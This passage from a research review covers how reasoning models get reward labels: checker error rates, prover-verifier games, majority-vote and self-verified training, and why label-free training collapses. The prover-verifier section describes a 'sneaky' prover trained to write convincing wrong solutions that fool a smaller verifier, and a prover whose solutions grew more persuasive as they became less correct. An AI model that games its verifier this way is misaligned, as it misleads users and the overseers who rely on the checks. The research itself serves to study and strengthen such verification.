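| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The average recall of 86% given in the paper's introduction matches the weakest checker's average on mathematics. The other two average 92% and 93%. If false positives are as rare as the precision suggests, J is close to the recall, which puts the checkers at roughly 0.35 to 0.58 on science questions. That makes them about as informative as the language-model judge that had a J of 0.50 on MATH-500, but they mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while the judge mostly erred by accepting wrong ones.

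Recall also fell as generators improved. It averaged 0.92 for two models trained to reason at length and was higher for weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly. Self-labels have the same weakness, since they also get worse as the generator gets better.

GPT-4o, not human annotators, produced the ground-truth labels for these responses by comparing each one with the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000, it agreed closely with two human annotators, with a kappa of 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). That seems good enough to support the broad pattern, though differences of one or two points between checkers may not mean much.

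The first section's figure of 38%, the share of a checker's rejected answers that were correct, comes from Xu and colleagues. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, then collected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models compared these with the reference answers, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of those 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

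The paper's abstract wrongly describes this as 38% of all model-generated responses. There were about a million responses, four per problem. If the checker was right to accept nearly all the others, its false-negative rate was about 10%, or higher if many responses had no boxed answer. A rate of 10% or somewhat more is in line with the mathematics columns in the table. The most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

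Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a line break or using another fraction command. Any rejection must therefore be a mistake, so no judge is needed. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two settings of the Math-Verify library disagreed on half of them. With the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, it accepted ½ written in LaTeX but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

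The paper describes its range of 53.8% to 95.2% as being for identical inputs, but it scores each checker only on the kinds of answer that checker is supposed to handle. If every checker is scored on all 31,266 rewrites, the paper's figures give a range of about 42% to 87%. The top score falls because the checker that earned it, which only tidies and compares text, rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. Neither range gives error rates for real solutions, since models don't produce all these variants equally often. They do suggest that a checker's settings can matter a great deal, and that many of its mistakes are easy to fix.

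A common fix is to run the rules first and pass only the rejected answers to a language model that can see the reference. When Huang and colleagues tested this on stored responses, recall rose by about three points and precision stayed around 98%. However, this method also brings back a learned judge, which a generator may learn to fool during training.

These studies support the claim that a checker's errors come mainly from how answers are written, and they don't support treating the errors as random. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. If a problem's reference answer is written in an unusual form, the checker may reject every correct solution. All these measurements largely exclude wrong reference answers, which cause further errors.

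### A game with a helpful and a sneaky prover

Besides rewarding correct solutions, the stored answers can be used to train a verifier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, training the verifier against a model that was trained to fool it. They wanted solutions that people could check easily, a property they called legibility.

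Researchers at OpenAI found that rewarding only correct final answers made solutions less legible. The prover (the model that writes the solutions) became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same question in several ways, and became largely unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

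The game pairs a prover from the GPT-4 family with a much smaller verifier from the same family. In the main runs, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. The prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's solutions should be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect. After each round, the group adds the new solutions to the training data for the next verifier, so tricks that fooled earlier verifiers stop working.

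In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but miscalculates 5 times 9 as 36. In the third round, it gives Shawna's age as 3 times 5, or 15, and multiplies that by five to get 75. The third-round mistake is harder to spot because the prover misreads the problem but does all the arithmetic correctly.

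#### Where the true label enters

A SymPy program computes $c(x,z)$, which is 1 if the final answer of solution $z$ matches the stored answer to problem $x$, and 0 otherwise. The ideal outcome meets two conditions that depend on $c$. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that when the verifier chooses its strategy first, the game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold. The proof assumes that provers can be any function from problems to solutions, which isn't true of real networks, so it explains the design but doesn't guarantee that training will reach that outcome.

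The group split the training problems into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover. Without this split, the verifier could score the prover's solutions using memorized answers, and training would reward the prover less for making its steps clear.

The verifier gives each solution a score $V(x,z)$ and learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big((V(x,z_1)-V(x,z_2))\cdot\operatorname{sign}(c(x,z_1)-c(x,z_2))\big)+\lambda V(x,z)^2\Big]$$

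where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. (The paper leaves out the minus sign before the logarithm, but its description of the method requires one.) The last term, weighted by a constant $\lambda$, keeps the scores centred near zero. Suppose the verifier gives a correct solution 1.5 and an incorrect one 0.5. The sign is positive, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If somebody swapped the two labels, the same scores would produce a loss of about 1.31, and training would push the verifier to prefer the wrong solution. If both solutions have the same label, the sign is zero and the pair teaches the verifier nothing about which is better.

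The prover's reward starts from the verifier's score minus the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. Call this $V'$. In the version that worked best, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}(2c-1)\,(2h-1)\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $h$ is 1 for the helpful role and 0 for the sneaky one. A solution with $V'$ = 0.8 therefore earns:

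| Role | Correct final answer | Incorrect final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Any solution that scores no better than average gets −1, whatever its role and answer. The prover therefore has to be convincing to earn a reward, and a convincing solution is rewarded or penalized depending on the label.

The sneaky prover's reward can't work if the verifier supplies the label. The prover is supposed to be rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. If the verifier's acceptance also labeled them correct, they would be penalized, and the prover would have no incentive to fool the verifier. A majority vote could supply the label instead, but in the shirt problem the vote chooses $48. The sneaky prover would then be rewarded for convincing solutions that end in the correct answer, $50, and the next verifier would learn to reject them.

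#### Results

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. The two provers shared one network, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers to rule out any effect of the sharing. After the first round, verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size resisted all three attacks for the 8,000 training steps the group ran. Verifiers a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to two of them until a late round. The group acknowledges that these tests can't show that a verifier would withstand every sneaky prover.

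The helpful prover became more accurate and remained legible. In the main human study, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements under the 45-second limit. They judged the trained helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the untrained prover's, although the trained one solved many more problems. Its accuracy rose about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone, and the group calls this shortfall a legibility tax. The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to spot is weaker, because it comes from a pilot study that the group says had design flaws.

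The size of the verifier mattered even with correct labels. When the verifier used one ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training was unstable and the solutions were poor. When it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the verifier did not become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. The group suspects that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. If the suspicion is right, reference answers don't fully solve the problem of shared errors. They correct the verifier after each round, but a similar prover can keep finding the errors that remain.

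Another version of the reward gave the prover the verifier's score if its answer suited its role, and a fixed −2 otherwise. This version did worse. The helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so a verifier could separate them by style without learning to check the mathematics. True labels don't prevent this, because style and correctness were so closely linked that a verifier could predict the label from either.

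The group also removed the label from the prover's reward, setting $R = V(x,z)$. The prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. In the early rounds, it learned to raise its score while its accuracy fell below 20%, at which point the group ended the round. The group then used the checker to collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from that round and trained the next verifier on them. Later verifiers generally withstood the prover for longer, some for the full 8,000 steps. They only sometimes became more resistant to the other attacks, and people's judgements of the solutions did not improve significantly, again in a pilot study with design flaws.

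These runs still used labels, because every new verifier learned from the checker. Within a round, however, the prover's only feedback came from a fixed verifier, and its solutions became more convincing as they became less correct. This is close to what critics of self-labels expect, except that the judge here was a separate and much smaller model.

#### How much people had verified

GSM8K was too small for these experiments, so the group added 100,000 problems that ChatGPT generated, about thirteen times as many as in GSM8K's own training set. The group describes the new problems as validated but accepts that some may have incorrect labels. In a preliminary analysis, it saw no significant difference in accuracy between verifiers trained on synthetic data and those trained on real data. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for taking reference answers from outside the game than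 for having people verify each one.

Kirchner and colleagues call their setting the easier case because they had answers they could use to improve both players. They leave problems with few or no trusted answers to future work, and suggest that a verifier for such problems might rely on signals such as the consistency of a model's answers.

### Separating solving from explaining

The legibility tax may come from training one model to be both right and clear. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn a finished solution into a readable one, and Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver for correct answers and freeze it. A translator then rewrites its solutions. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it must argue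 for an incorrect answer. The sneaky translator receives the stored answer because it would otherwise have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

Let $v'$ be the verifier's score for a translation, adjusted so that the average in its group is zero, and let $c_s$ be 1 if the solver's answer is correct and 0 if not. A translation that has the wrong kind of answer for its role, or scores no better than average, gets −2. The others get

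$$R=\begin{cases}v' & \text{in the sneaky role}\\ (2c_s-1)\,v' & \text{in the faithful role}\end{cases}$$

When the solver is wrong, $c_s$ is 0 and the faithful translator loses reward if its translation is convincing. The aim is to keep the solver's error without hiding it. This reward again requires the true label, and so does training the verifier, which learns from both kinds of translation.

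Kim and Lee tested the system on 1,024 school problems. The solver answered 57.0% correctly and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their reproduction of the original game. The translator's lead is not decisive, because it was prompted to end with the solver's answer and would nearly match the solver's accuracy just by following the prompt. The paper has no human test of whether the translations are easier to check, which is what matters.

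The reproduction is also a doubtful baseline. It kept only about a quarter of the gain from training for correct answers, whereas the original game kept half. It used different models, prompts, training methods and verifier loss. Kim and Lee mention that the tax may also have arisen because the ordinary prover could not reason privately before writing its explanation.

Their worked example gives some reason for caution. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so it lent 168 in total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation calculates 126 books for today and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has almost the same steps but gives 126 as its answer. A final-answer label marks the first correct and the second incorrect, but it can't penalise the first for skipping the addition. A verifier could tell them apart by doing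 the addition itself, but then the explanation has not helped much.

People had not individually verified these answers either. The problems came from the GSM8K-Aug dataset. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) created it by showing GPT-4 five GSM8K training problems at a time and asking for similar ones. Repeating this 80,000 times produced 400,000 examples.

### Problems without a checkable answer

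The approach described so far depends on a stored answer that a program can recognise. Nobody can store the correct answer to whether a business plan is sound or an essay is persuasive, and nobody yet knows the answer to an open research question. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to matter less where true answers are too hard or expensive to collect. The labels are therefore most trustworthy on problems people can already solve, where they are least needed.

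Defenders reply that the verifier needs such problems only for training. Once it can recognise a bad argument in mathematics, it may recognise one elsewhere, and training on varied subjects should help. Kirchner and colleagues hoped for this but could not test it, because they used a single dataset. But Xu and colleagues found that generators trained on problems with easily checked answers did poorly on problems whose answers were hard to check. Their result covers only generators and mathematics, so it doesn't refute the hope for verifiers, but it is a reason not to assume easy transfer by default.

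A more modest reply is that developers can enlarge the set of checkable problems. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses problems whose answers are complex mathematical expressions rather than numbers, and checks them with a language model instead of matching rules. In its training experiments, using a strong model as the checker was important when answers were hard to check, but made less difference on DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers. This approach lets a checker handle more kinds of answer, but it doesn't extend to problems that nobody has solved.

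*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) goes further by checking answers without a stored answer key. A model receives a false mathematical claim and must produce a counterexample. For the claim that every group with four elements is cyclic, it could give the Klein four-group, in which no single element generates the rest. Many counterexamples may work, so listing the acceptable answers would be impractical. Instead, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a program for each theorem that tests whether a proposed counterexample meets the conditions.

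A model wrote these checkers, so they had to be checked too. The researchers found it slow and subjective to judge the code itself, so an author with graduate training in the relevant areas judged 177 of the proposed examples instead. The programs had accepted 101, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. J is about 0.95 on this sample, though it rests on one person's judgement and on examples from the models in the study. The programs also use shortcuts that would fail in some theoretical cases, and a model trained longer against them might find those cases.

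## The case for labels the model makes itself

The counterexample programs work without stored answers, but a person still had to check whether they were any good. Advocates of self-labels doubt that people can keep providing this kind of help. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026), Kato, Chu and colleagues point out that textbooks and online forums contain plenty of questions, but in law or medicine an expert has to confirm each answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues add that reliable answers become harder to get as models reach or pass the level of human experts. Experiments also support self-labels, since training without any answers often recovers most of the gain from training with them.

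### Letting the majority decide

The best-known demonstration is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, built on majority votes. For each question, it works like this:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answers.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
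4. The rewards update the model through the usual comparison within the group. When the question comes round again, the updated model votes afresh.

If 30 of the 64 solutions to the kennel problem give 147 as the answer, 12 give 49, and the rest disagree with each other, 147 becomes the label without anyone having to know whether it is right.

The group trained each model on the questions of a benchmark, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of solutions that were correct before and after training:

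| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers, which should give about the best result possible on a fixed set of questions. The majority-vote run stayed close to this one throughout. A model can also surpass its initial majority vote, because the votes improve as the model does. On AMC, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions ended up more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the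 model wasn't just settling on answers to particular questions.

Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used an average of 2,339 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 questions and 1,751 on the hardest, with a limit of 3,072. Since it wrote more on easy questions than on hard ones, it was presumably often failing to stop. After training, it used 624 tokens on the easiest questions. Learning to finish an answer cleanly would raise the score a lot, and a model can learn that without accurate labels.

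Contamination is another worry, because a vote among memorised answers would look like reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. But neither explanation accounts for all the gains. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, though by less, and a reasoning model with room for 32,768 tokens rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

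### Right rewards from a wrong label

The method works on AIME even though the model's votes there were mostly wrong. Zuo and colleagues' explanation is that a wrong label can still produce right rewards. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Four solutions share a wrong value, one is correct, and the other 11 are wrong in 11 different ways. The shared wrong value wins the vote and becomes the label, so the four solutions that match it wrongly get a reward of 1 and the correct one wrongly gets 0. But the other 11 don't match the label either, so they get 0, as they should, and 11 of the 16 rewards are right.

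The group calls these lucky hits and measured how common they are. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, 37% of its majority labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were. Its most frequent answers made up 16.6% of its predictions, so most of its errors were scattered across different answers. Over the whole run, label accuracy rarely went above 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

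These reward accuracies make the labels look better than they are, for the same reason that plain accuracy was a poor summary in the first section. In the 16-answer example, a labeller that marked everything incorrect would get 15 of 16 right and teach the model nothing. The vote accepts 4 of the 15 wrong solutions and rejects the only correct one, so its false-positive rate is 27% and its false-negative rate is 100%. That gives a J of about −0.27, which is negative because the vote accepts wrong solutions at a higher rate than correct ones. Likewise, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about 13% of the AIME questions before training, so giving every solution a reward of zero would have been right about 87% of the time.

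The useful signal has to come from the other questions. If the vote is correct and the program reads the answers properly, every reward is correct and J is 1. The vote was correct on about 11 of the 30 AIME questions. For reward accuracy to average 92%, about 87% of the rewards on the remaining questions must have been right. Lucky hits therefore limit the harm from wrong votes, because few solutions share the winning answer, but they are weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

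Sampling more solutions fixes only some wrong votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes. In a small sample, an answer the model doesn't usually prefer can win by chance, and more samples fix this. But if the model's preferred answer is wrong, more samples only make the wrong label more certain. In the shirt problem, the model answers $48 half the time and $50 less often, so a vote of five might pick $50 by luck, but a vote of 5,000 almost certainly won't. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a vote keeps only the winning answer, so a 33-to-31 result and a unanimous one produce equally firm labels.

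### Filtering by the model's own verdicts

A vote also requires final answers that a program can compare, so it can't label a proof, whereas written verdicts can, at least in principle. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, used written verdicts to turn questions without answers into a training set. They took 53,125 mathematics questions, 26,041 science questions and 9,168 programming questions from an existing collection and discarded the solutions that came with them. The model then wrote eight solutions to each question and judged each solution in three stages.

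In the first stage, the model reads only the solution, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the real one. This should catch a solution to the kennel problem that works out the food for one day instead of a week. In the second stage, the model looks for errors of fact, arithmetic or logic. In the third, it solves the problem itself and accepts the candidate only if it is complete and correct. Each stage runs five times, and a single rejection rules out the solution. The researchers then train the model once on the first surviving solution to each question.

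Requiring unanimity can reject many correct solutions. If each of the 15 verdicts independently accepts a correct solution 90% of the time, the solution survives only 21% of the time. If all eight candidates are correct, the chance that at least one survives is about 84%, so strict filtering needs many candidates. Such filtering is extremely effective against wrong solutions that the model accepts by accident. But if the model accepts a wrong solution because of a misconception, the 15 verdicts aren't independent, and repeating them helps very little.

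Lee and Liang varied the filter while training Qwen3-4B. These are the results for mathematics on AIME 2026 and HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT:

| Training data | AIME 2026 | HMMT | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 59.3 | 39.3 | |
| Unfiltered solutions | 62.3 | 41.0 | 2.4 |
| One simple question about correctness, asked five times | 64.7 | 43.7 | 4.9 |
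| Three stages, each run once | 61.0 | 44.7 | 3.6 |
| Three stages, each run three times | 61.0 | 45.7 | 4.1 |
| Three stages, each run five times | 69.3 | 46.0 | 8.4 |

The abstract reports a gain of 16.7 points in mathematics, which is the sum of the gains on the two benchmarks. The average gain is 8.4 points, and it depends heavily on one AIME 2026 score. AIME 2026 is a small test, and every other three-stage setting scored between 60.3 and 64.0 on it. Going from three runs per stage to five added 8.3 points on AIME 2026 but 0.3 on HMMT. On the four benchmarks that Lee and Liang used for validation, the same filter beat unfiltered training by only about 1.2 points on average. It seems safe to conclude that the model gained a few points from its own solutions and that filtering added something, but not that filtering more than tripled the gain.

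Filtering mattered more for programming. Unfiltered training lowered the two test scores by 2.1 and 1.1 points, while the strictest filter raised them by 3.9 and 4.4. A weak filter, with four candidates and one run per stage, also left both scores below the initial model's. In science, unfiltered training raised scores by 5.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. In mathematics, training on every accepted solution instead of one per question cut the average gain from 8.4 to 4.9 points.

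The method raised average scores in all three subjects for models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, though the smallest model got slightly worse on Humanity's Last Exam. Lee and Liang also tried applying the same effort at test time, with up to 168 calls to the model per question. Training on the filtered data did better in five of six comparisons while using one call per question. Lee and Liang acknowledge that the filter can accept wrong solutions and that training on these may reinforce systematic mistakes.

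The experiment still used some human-verified answers. Lee and Liang chose which version of each trained model to keep by testing the versions on benchmarks with answer keys. According to He and colleagues, the Qwen3 models had also already been through reinforcement learning with checked answers. That training may have given them some of their ability to judge.

That ability improves with training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models only to judge their own solutions, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. On six mathematics benchmarks, the models became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% after training to judge and 38.9% after training to solve, and the judge-trained version used about a quarter as many tokens.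 The smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3%.

Chen and colleagues stress that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge answers. Their results support this for the two smaller models, but the largest model's judging score rose 4.4 points after training on solving, compared with 5.0 after training on judging. The experiments show that judging is worth learning, but every training label came from a checker with reference answers, the kind of label that advocates of self-labels hope to avoid.

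Wen, Ankner and colleagues came closer to training a verifier without true labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their method starts with a few random labels. It then repeatedly adds or changes labels so that the model can predict each one more easily from the others, while avoiding contradictions, such as labeling two solutions to the same GSM8K problem correct when their final answers differ. A model trained on the resulting labels judged GSM8K solutions about as well as one trained on the true labels.

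Labels can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, though. If a model always undoes a 20% discount by adding 20%, labels based on that rule won't contradict one another. The group also found that the method recovers only concepts that already stand out to the model, so it could not discover an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. GSM8K is also a favourable test because it has been public since 2021, and Kato and colleagues mention concerns that its problems have leaked into training data.

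### Why the gains run out

The successes so far come from small sets of questions or a single round of training. He et al. asked what happens when label-free training continues on a large set. Zuo led this project and was also the first author of *TTRL*, so the criticism comes partly from people who developed the method.

One study trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote labels and once with true ones. At first, the model trained on majority-vote labels did as well as the one trained on true labels, or better. Later, its solutions agreed with the vote more and more often, so its reward kept rising, but a smaller share of the rewards was correct and its test scores fell. In one majority-vote run described in Gupta and Joshi's review, reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

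To prevent this, the group tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of solutions per question and the penalty for drifting away from the original model, for five label-free rewards. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even when they combined all the changes that had made training more stable, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

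The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding a solution for its total probability made solutions very short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token made the model repeat itself. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail.

He and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for what a vote does to a model. Let $p$ be the probability that a solution ends in the majority answer, and let $\beta$ measure how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If the model adapted fully to one vote, the new probability would be

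$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 25% goes to 48%, then 71%, then 87%. A real training step moves it in the same direction, but only part of the way. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Voting makes the model more certain of what it already preferred, which the group calls sharpening.

Sharpening also reduces the number of lucky hits. In the 16-answer example, 11 rewards were right because 11 wrong answers were scattered and didn't match the shared wrong value. As training makes that value more common, fewer answers differ from it. Once all 16 solutions give that value, every reward is wrong.

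But sharpening can't fully explain why the model collapses. It better explains why label-free training stops helping. The group's proof assumes that the majority answer to each question stays the same. If it did, reward accuracy would level off at the share of questions whose first vote was right. Instead, it fell almost to zero for some models, including Llama-3.1-8B by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, so these models must also have lost majorities that were correct at first. The group suspects that large datasets push the model into a general change of behaviour that no longer depends on the question.

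Their experiment with dataset size fits this. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to a decline. Training on the small sets changed the model less. This partly reconciles the collapse with the results of TTRL, which trained on a few dozen to a few hundred questions, but 600 steps are too few to show that small sets stay safe indefinitely. The starting model also matters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a reasoning model's solutions, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 for the whole run on the large set.

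He et al. chose 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong and trained a model only on those. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, but the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. A supporter could take this as proof that wrong labels are harmless in small amounts, but it also suggests that the improvement didn't depend on whether the labels were correct. If so, part of what looks like learning from self-labels is a one-time gain in decisiveness or formatting. When the group trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

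Average scores can also hide damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models stopped solving 21.6% of problems after majority-vote training and started solving only 0.7%, while average accuracy held steady or rose. Song and colleagues saw a similar loss of problems that models had solved only occasionally when they trained the models on the models' own accepted solutions.

He and colleagues were more hopeful about written verdicts on tasks that are easy to check. They had models reward their own attempts at Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judgement, then recovered and stayed above 50% accuracy. Actual performance kept rising. A version of the model trained to follow instructions went from above 60% to more than 80%, whereas the base model learned with only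 one of the two judging prompts. This is decent evidence that models can keep improving under a poor judge, at least for a while. But a few lines of code can check a Countdown solution perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on problems where people lack the answers.

### Adding a little outside evidence

Several groups have responded to the collapse by keeping self-labels and checking them sparingly. Checking the answer that wins the vote takes the least effort, because one check covers every solution to the question. In JURY-RL, a method that Gupta and Joshi review, the model votes as before, but the winning answer must also be proved in Lean. With this method, one model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 with true labels, and two other models also matched their true-label results.

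The proof step can make mistakes because a program first has to translate the question and answer into a formal statement, and it may translate them wrongly. The review reports a precision of 84.5% for this pipeline, so about one in six of the answers it confirms is wrong. Training with the pipeline still matched training with the true labels, which suggests that an outside check can be fairly inaccurate and still be useful, provided its errors aren't the ones the model is inclined to make. Translation errors presumably have little to do with the misconceptions behind a wrong vote.

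*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an even weaker check. It describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards, gains votes in the next round, and so earns more rewards. To break this cycle, a tool tests the solutions, and those that pass get more weight in the vote. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the solutions that passed were correct, yet the weighted vote beat the ordinary one for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

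A small example shows how that is possible. Suppose four of 16 solutions share a wrong value, three are correct and nine are scattered errors. The tool passes two of the correct solutions, one of the four and three of the nine, so only a third of what it passes is correct. If a passing solution counts as three votes and a failing one counts as one, the wrong value gets six votes and the correct answer gets seven. The tool passes correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones, and that is enough to change the result of a close vote. In the real experiments, discarding every solution that failed the test made results worse. With such a weak tool, a strict filter will sometimes discard all the correct solutions, along with the evidence from the vote.

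A developer can also pay for true labels on some of the problems. Gupta and Joshi report on a study called *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), in which true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not if they chose them at random. For a dataset of 17,000 problems, that means 3,400 labels. The saving depends on finding the problems where a label helps most, because a random fifth will include many where the vote was already right.

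Kato and colleagues reduced the number of labels much further by training a verifier on them. They used a model with half a billion parameters, small enough that a developer with little money could run it:

1. The model solves 200 problems that have reference answers, and a checker labels the solutions.
2. A second copy of the model learns to predict those labels.
3. The original model solves 100,000 problems without reference answers.
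4. The verifier keeps the solutions that it accepts with high confidence, 2,911 in all.
5. The original model trains on these and the 200 labelled problems.

Accuracy on 500 test problems was 25.2% before training, 26.6% after training on the 200 labelled problems alone, and 30.1% with the added solutions. Training on 3,000 labelled problems gave 30.6%. Kato and colleagues describe their method as matching 10 to 15 times as much labelled data. The true ratio is lower because they used another 500 problems with answers to decide when to stop training, for a total of 700. With 500 test problems, each score is also uncertain by about two points either way, so the 3.5-point gain over training on the 200 labelled problems alone is less certain than it looks. Still, the design makes good use of a small number of checked answers by using them for the judge, which can then label as many solutions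 as the generator can write.

DeepSeek took a similar route with proofs. He and colleagues cite its *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) as support for self-verification because the system uses a model's assessments of proofs as rewards. But the initial labels came from mathematical experts, who scored model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier learned to predict these scores. Experts also rated the verifier's written criticisms to train another model to detect objections the verifier had made up.

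DeepSeek then switched to automatic labelling. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many independent assessments, and other runs of the model checked whether the faults it reported were real. A proof got a low score if enough of these objections held up and full marks if none did. Unclear cases could go to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek used no human labels for new proofs, and it reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. By then, the models producing the labels had all learned from the experts' scores.

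## Which label errors damage training

Models trained about as well with an error-prone Lean-based check as with true labels, but long training on majority votes made them collapse. Some researchers argue that wrong labels mostly cancel out over many problems, and others argue that they spoil the model. Much of the disagreement comes from studying different kinds of error. In the kind that is easiest to analyse, the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the solution is correct.

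### Errors that depend only on correctness

The first section gave the average label for such errors as the false-positive rate plus $J r^*$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. If $\bar r^*$ is the share of a group's solutions that really are correct, the group mean averages the false-positive rate plus $J\bar r^*$, and subtracting it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{label}-\text{group mean}] = J\,(r^*-\bar r^*)$$

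Suppose two of eight solutions to the kennel problem are correct, and the labeller has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, so J is 0.7. A correct solution's label averages 0.8 and an incorrect one's averages 0.1, so the group mean is 0.275. Correct solutions are 0.525 above the mean and incorrect ones are 0.175 below it. With perfect labels, the differences would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors shrink both to 70% of their true size. Swapping the two error rates changes the average labels but not these differences.

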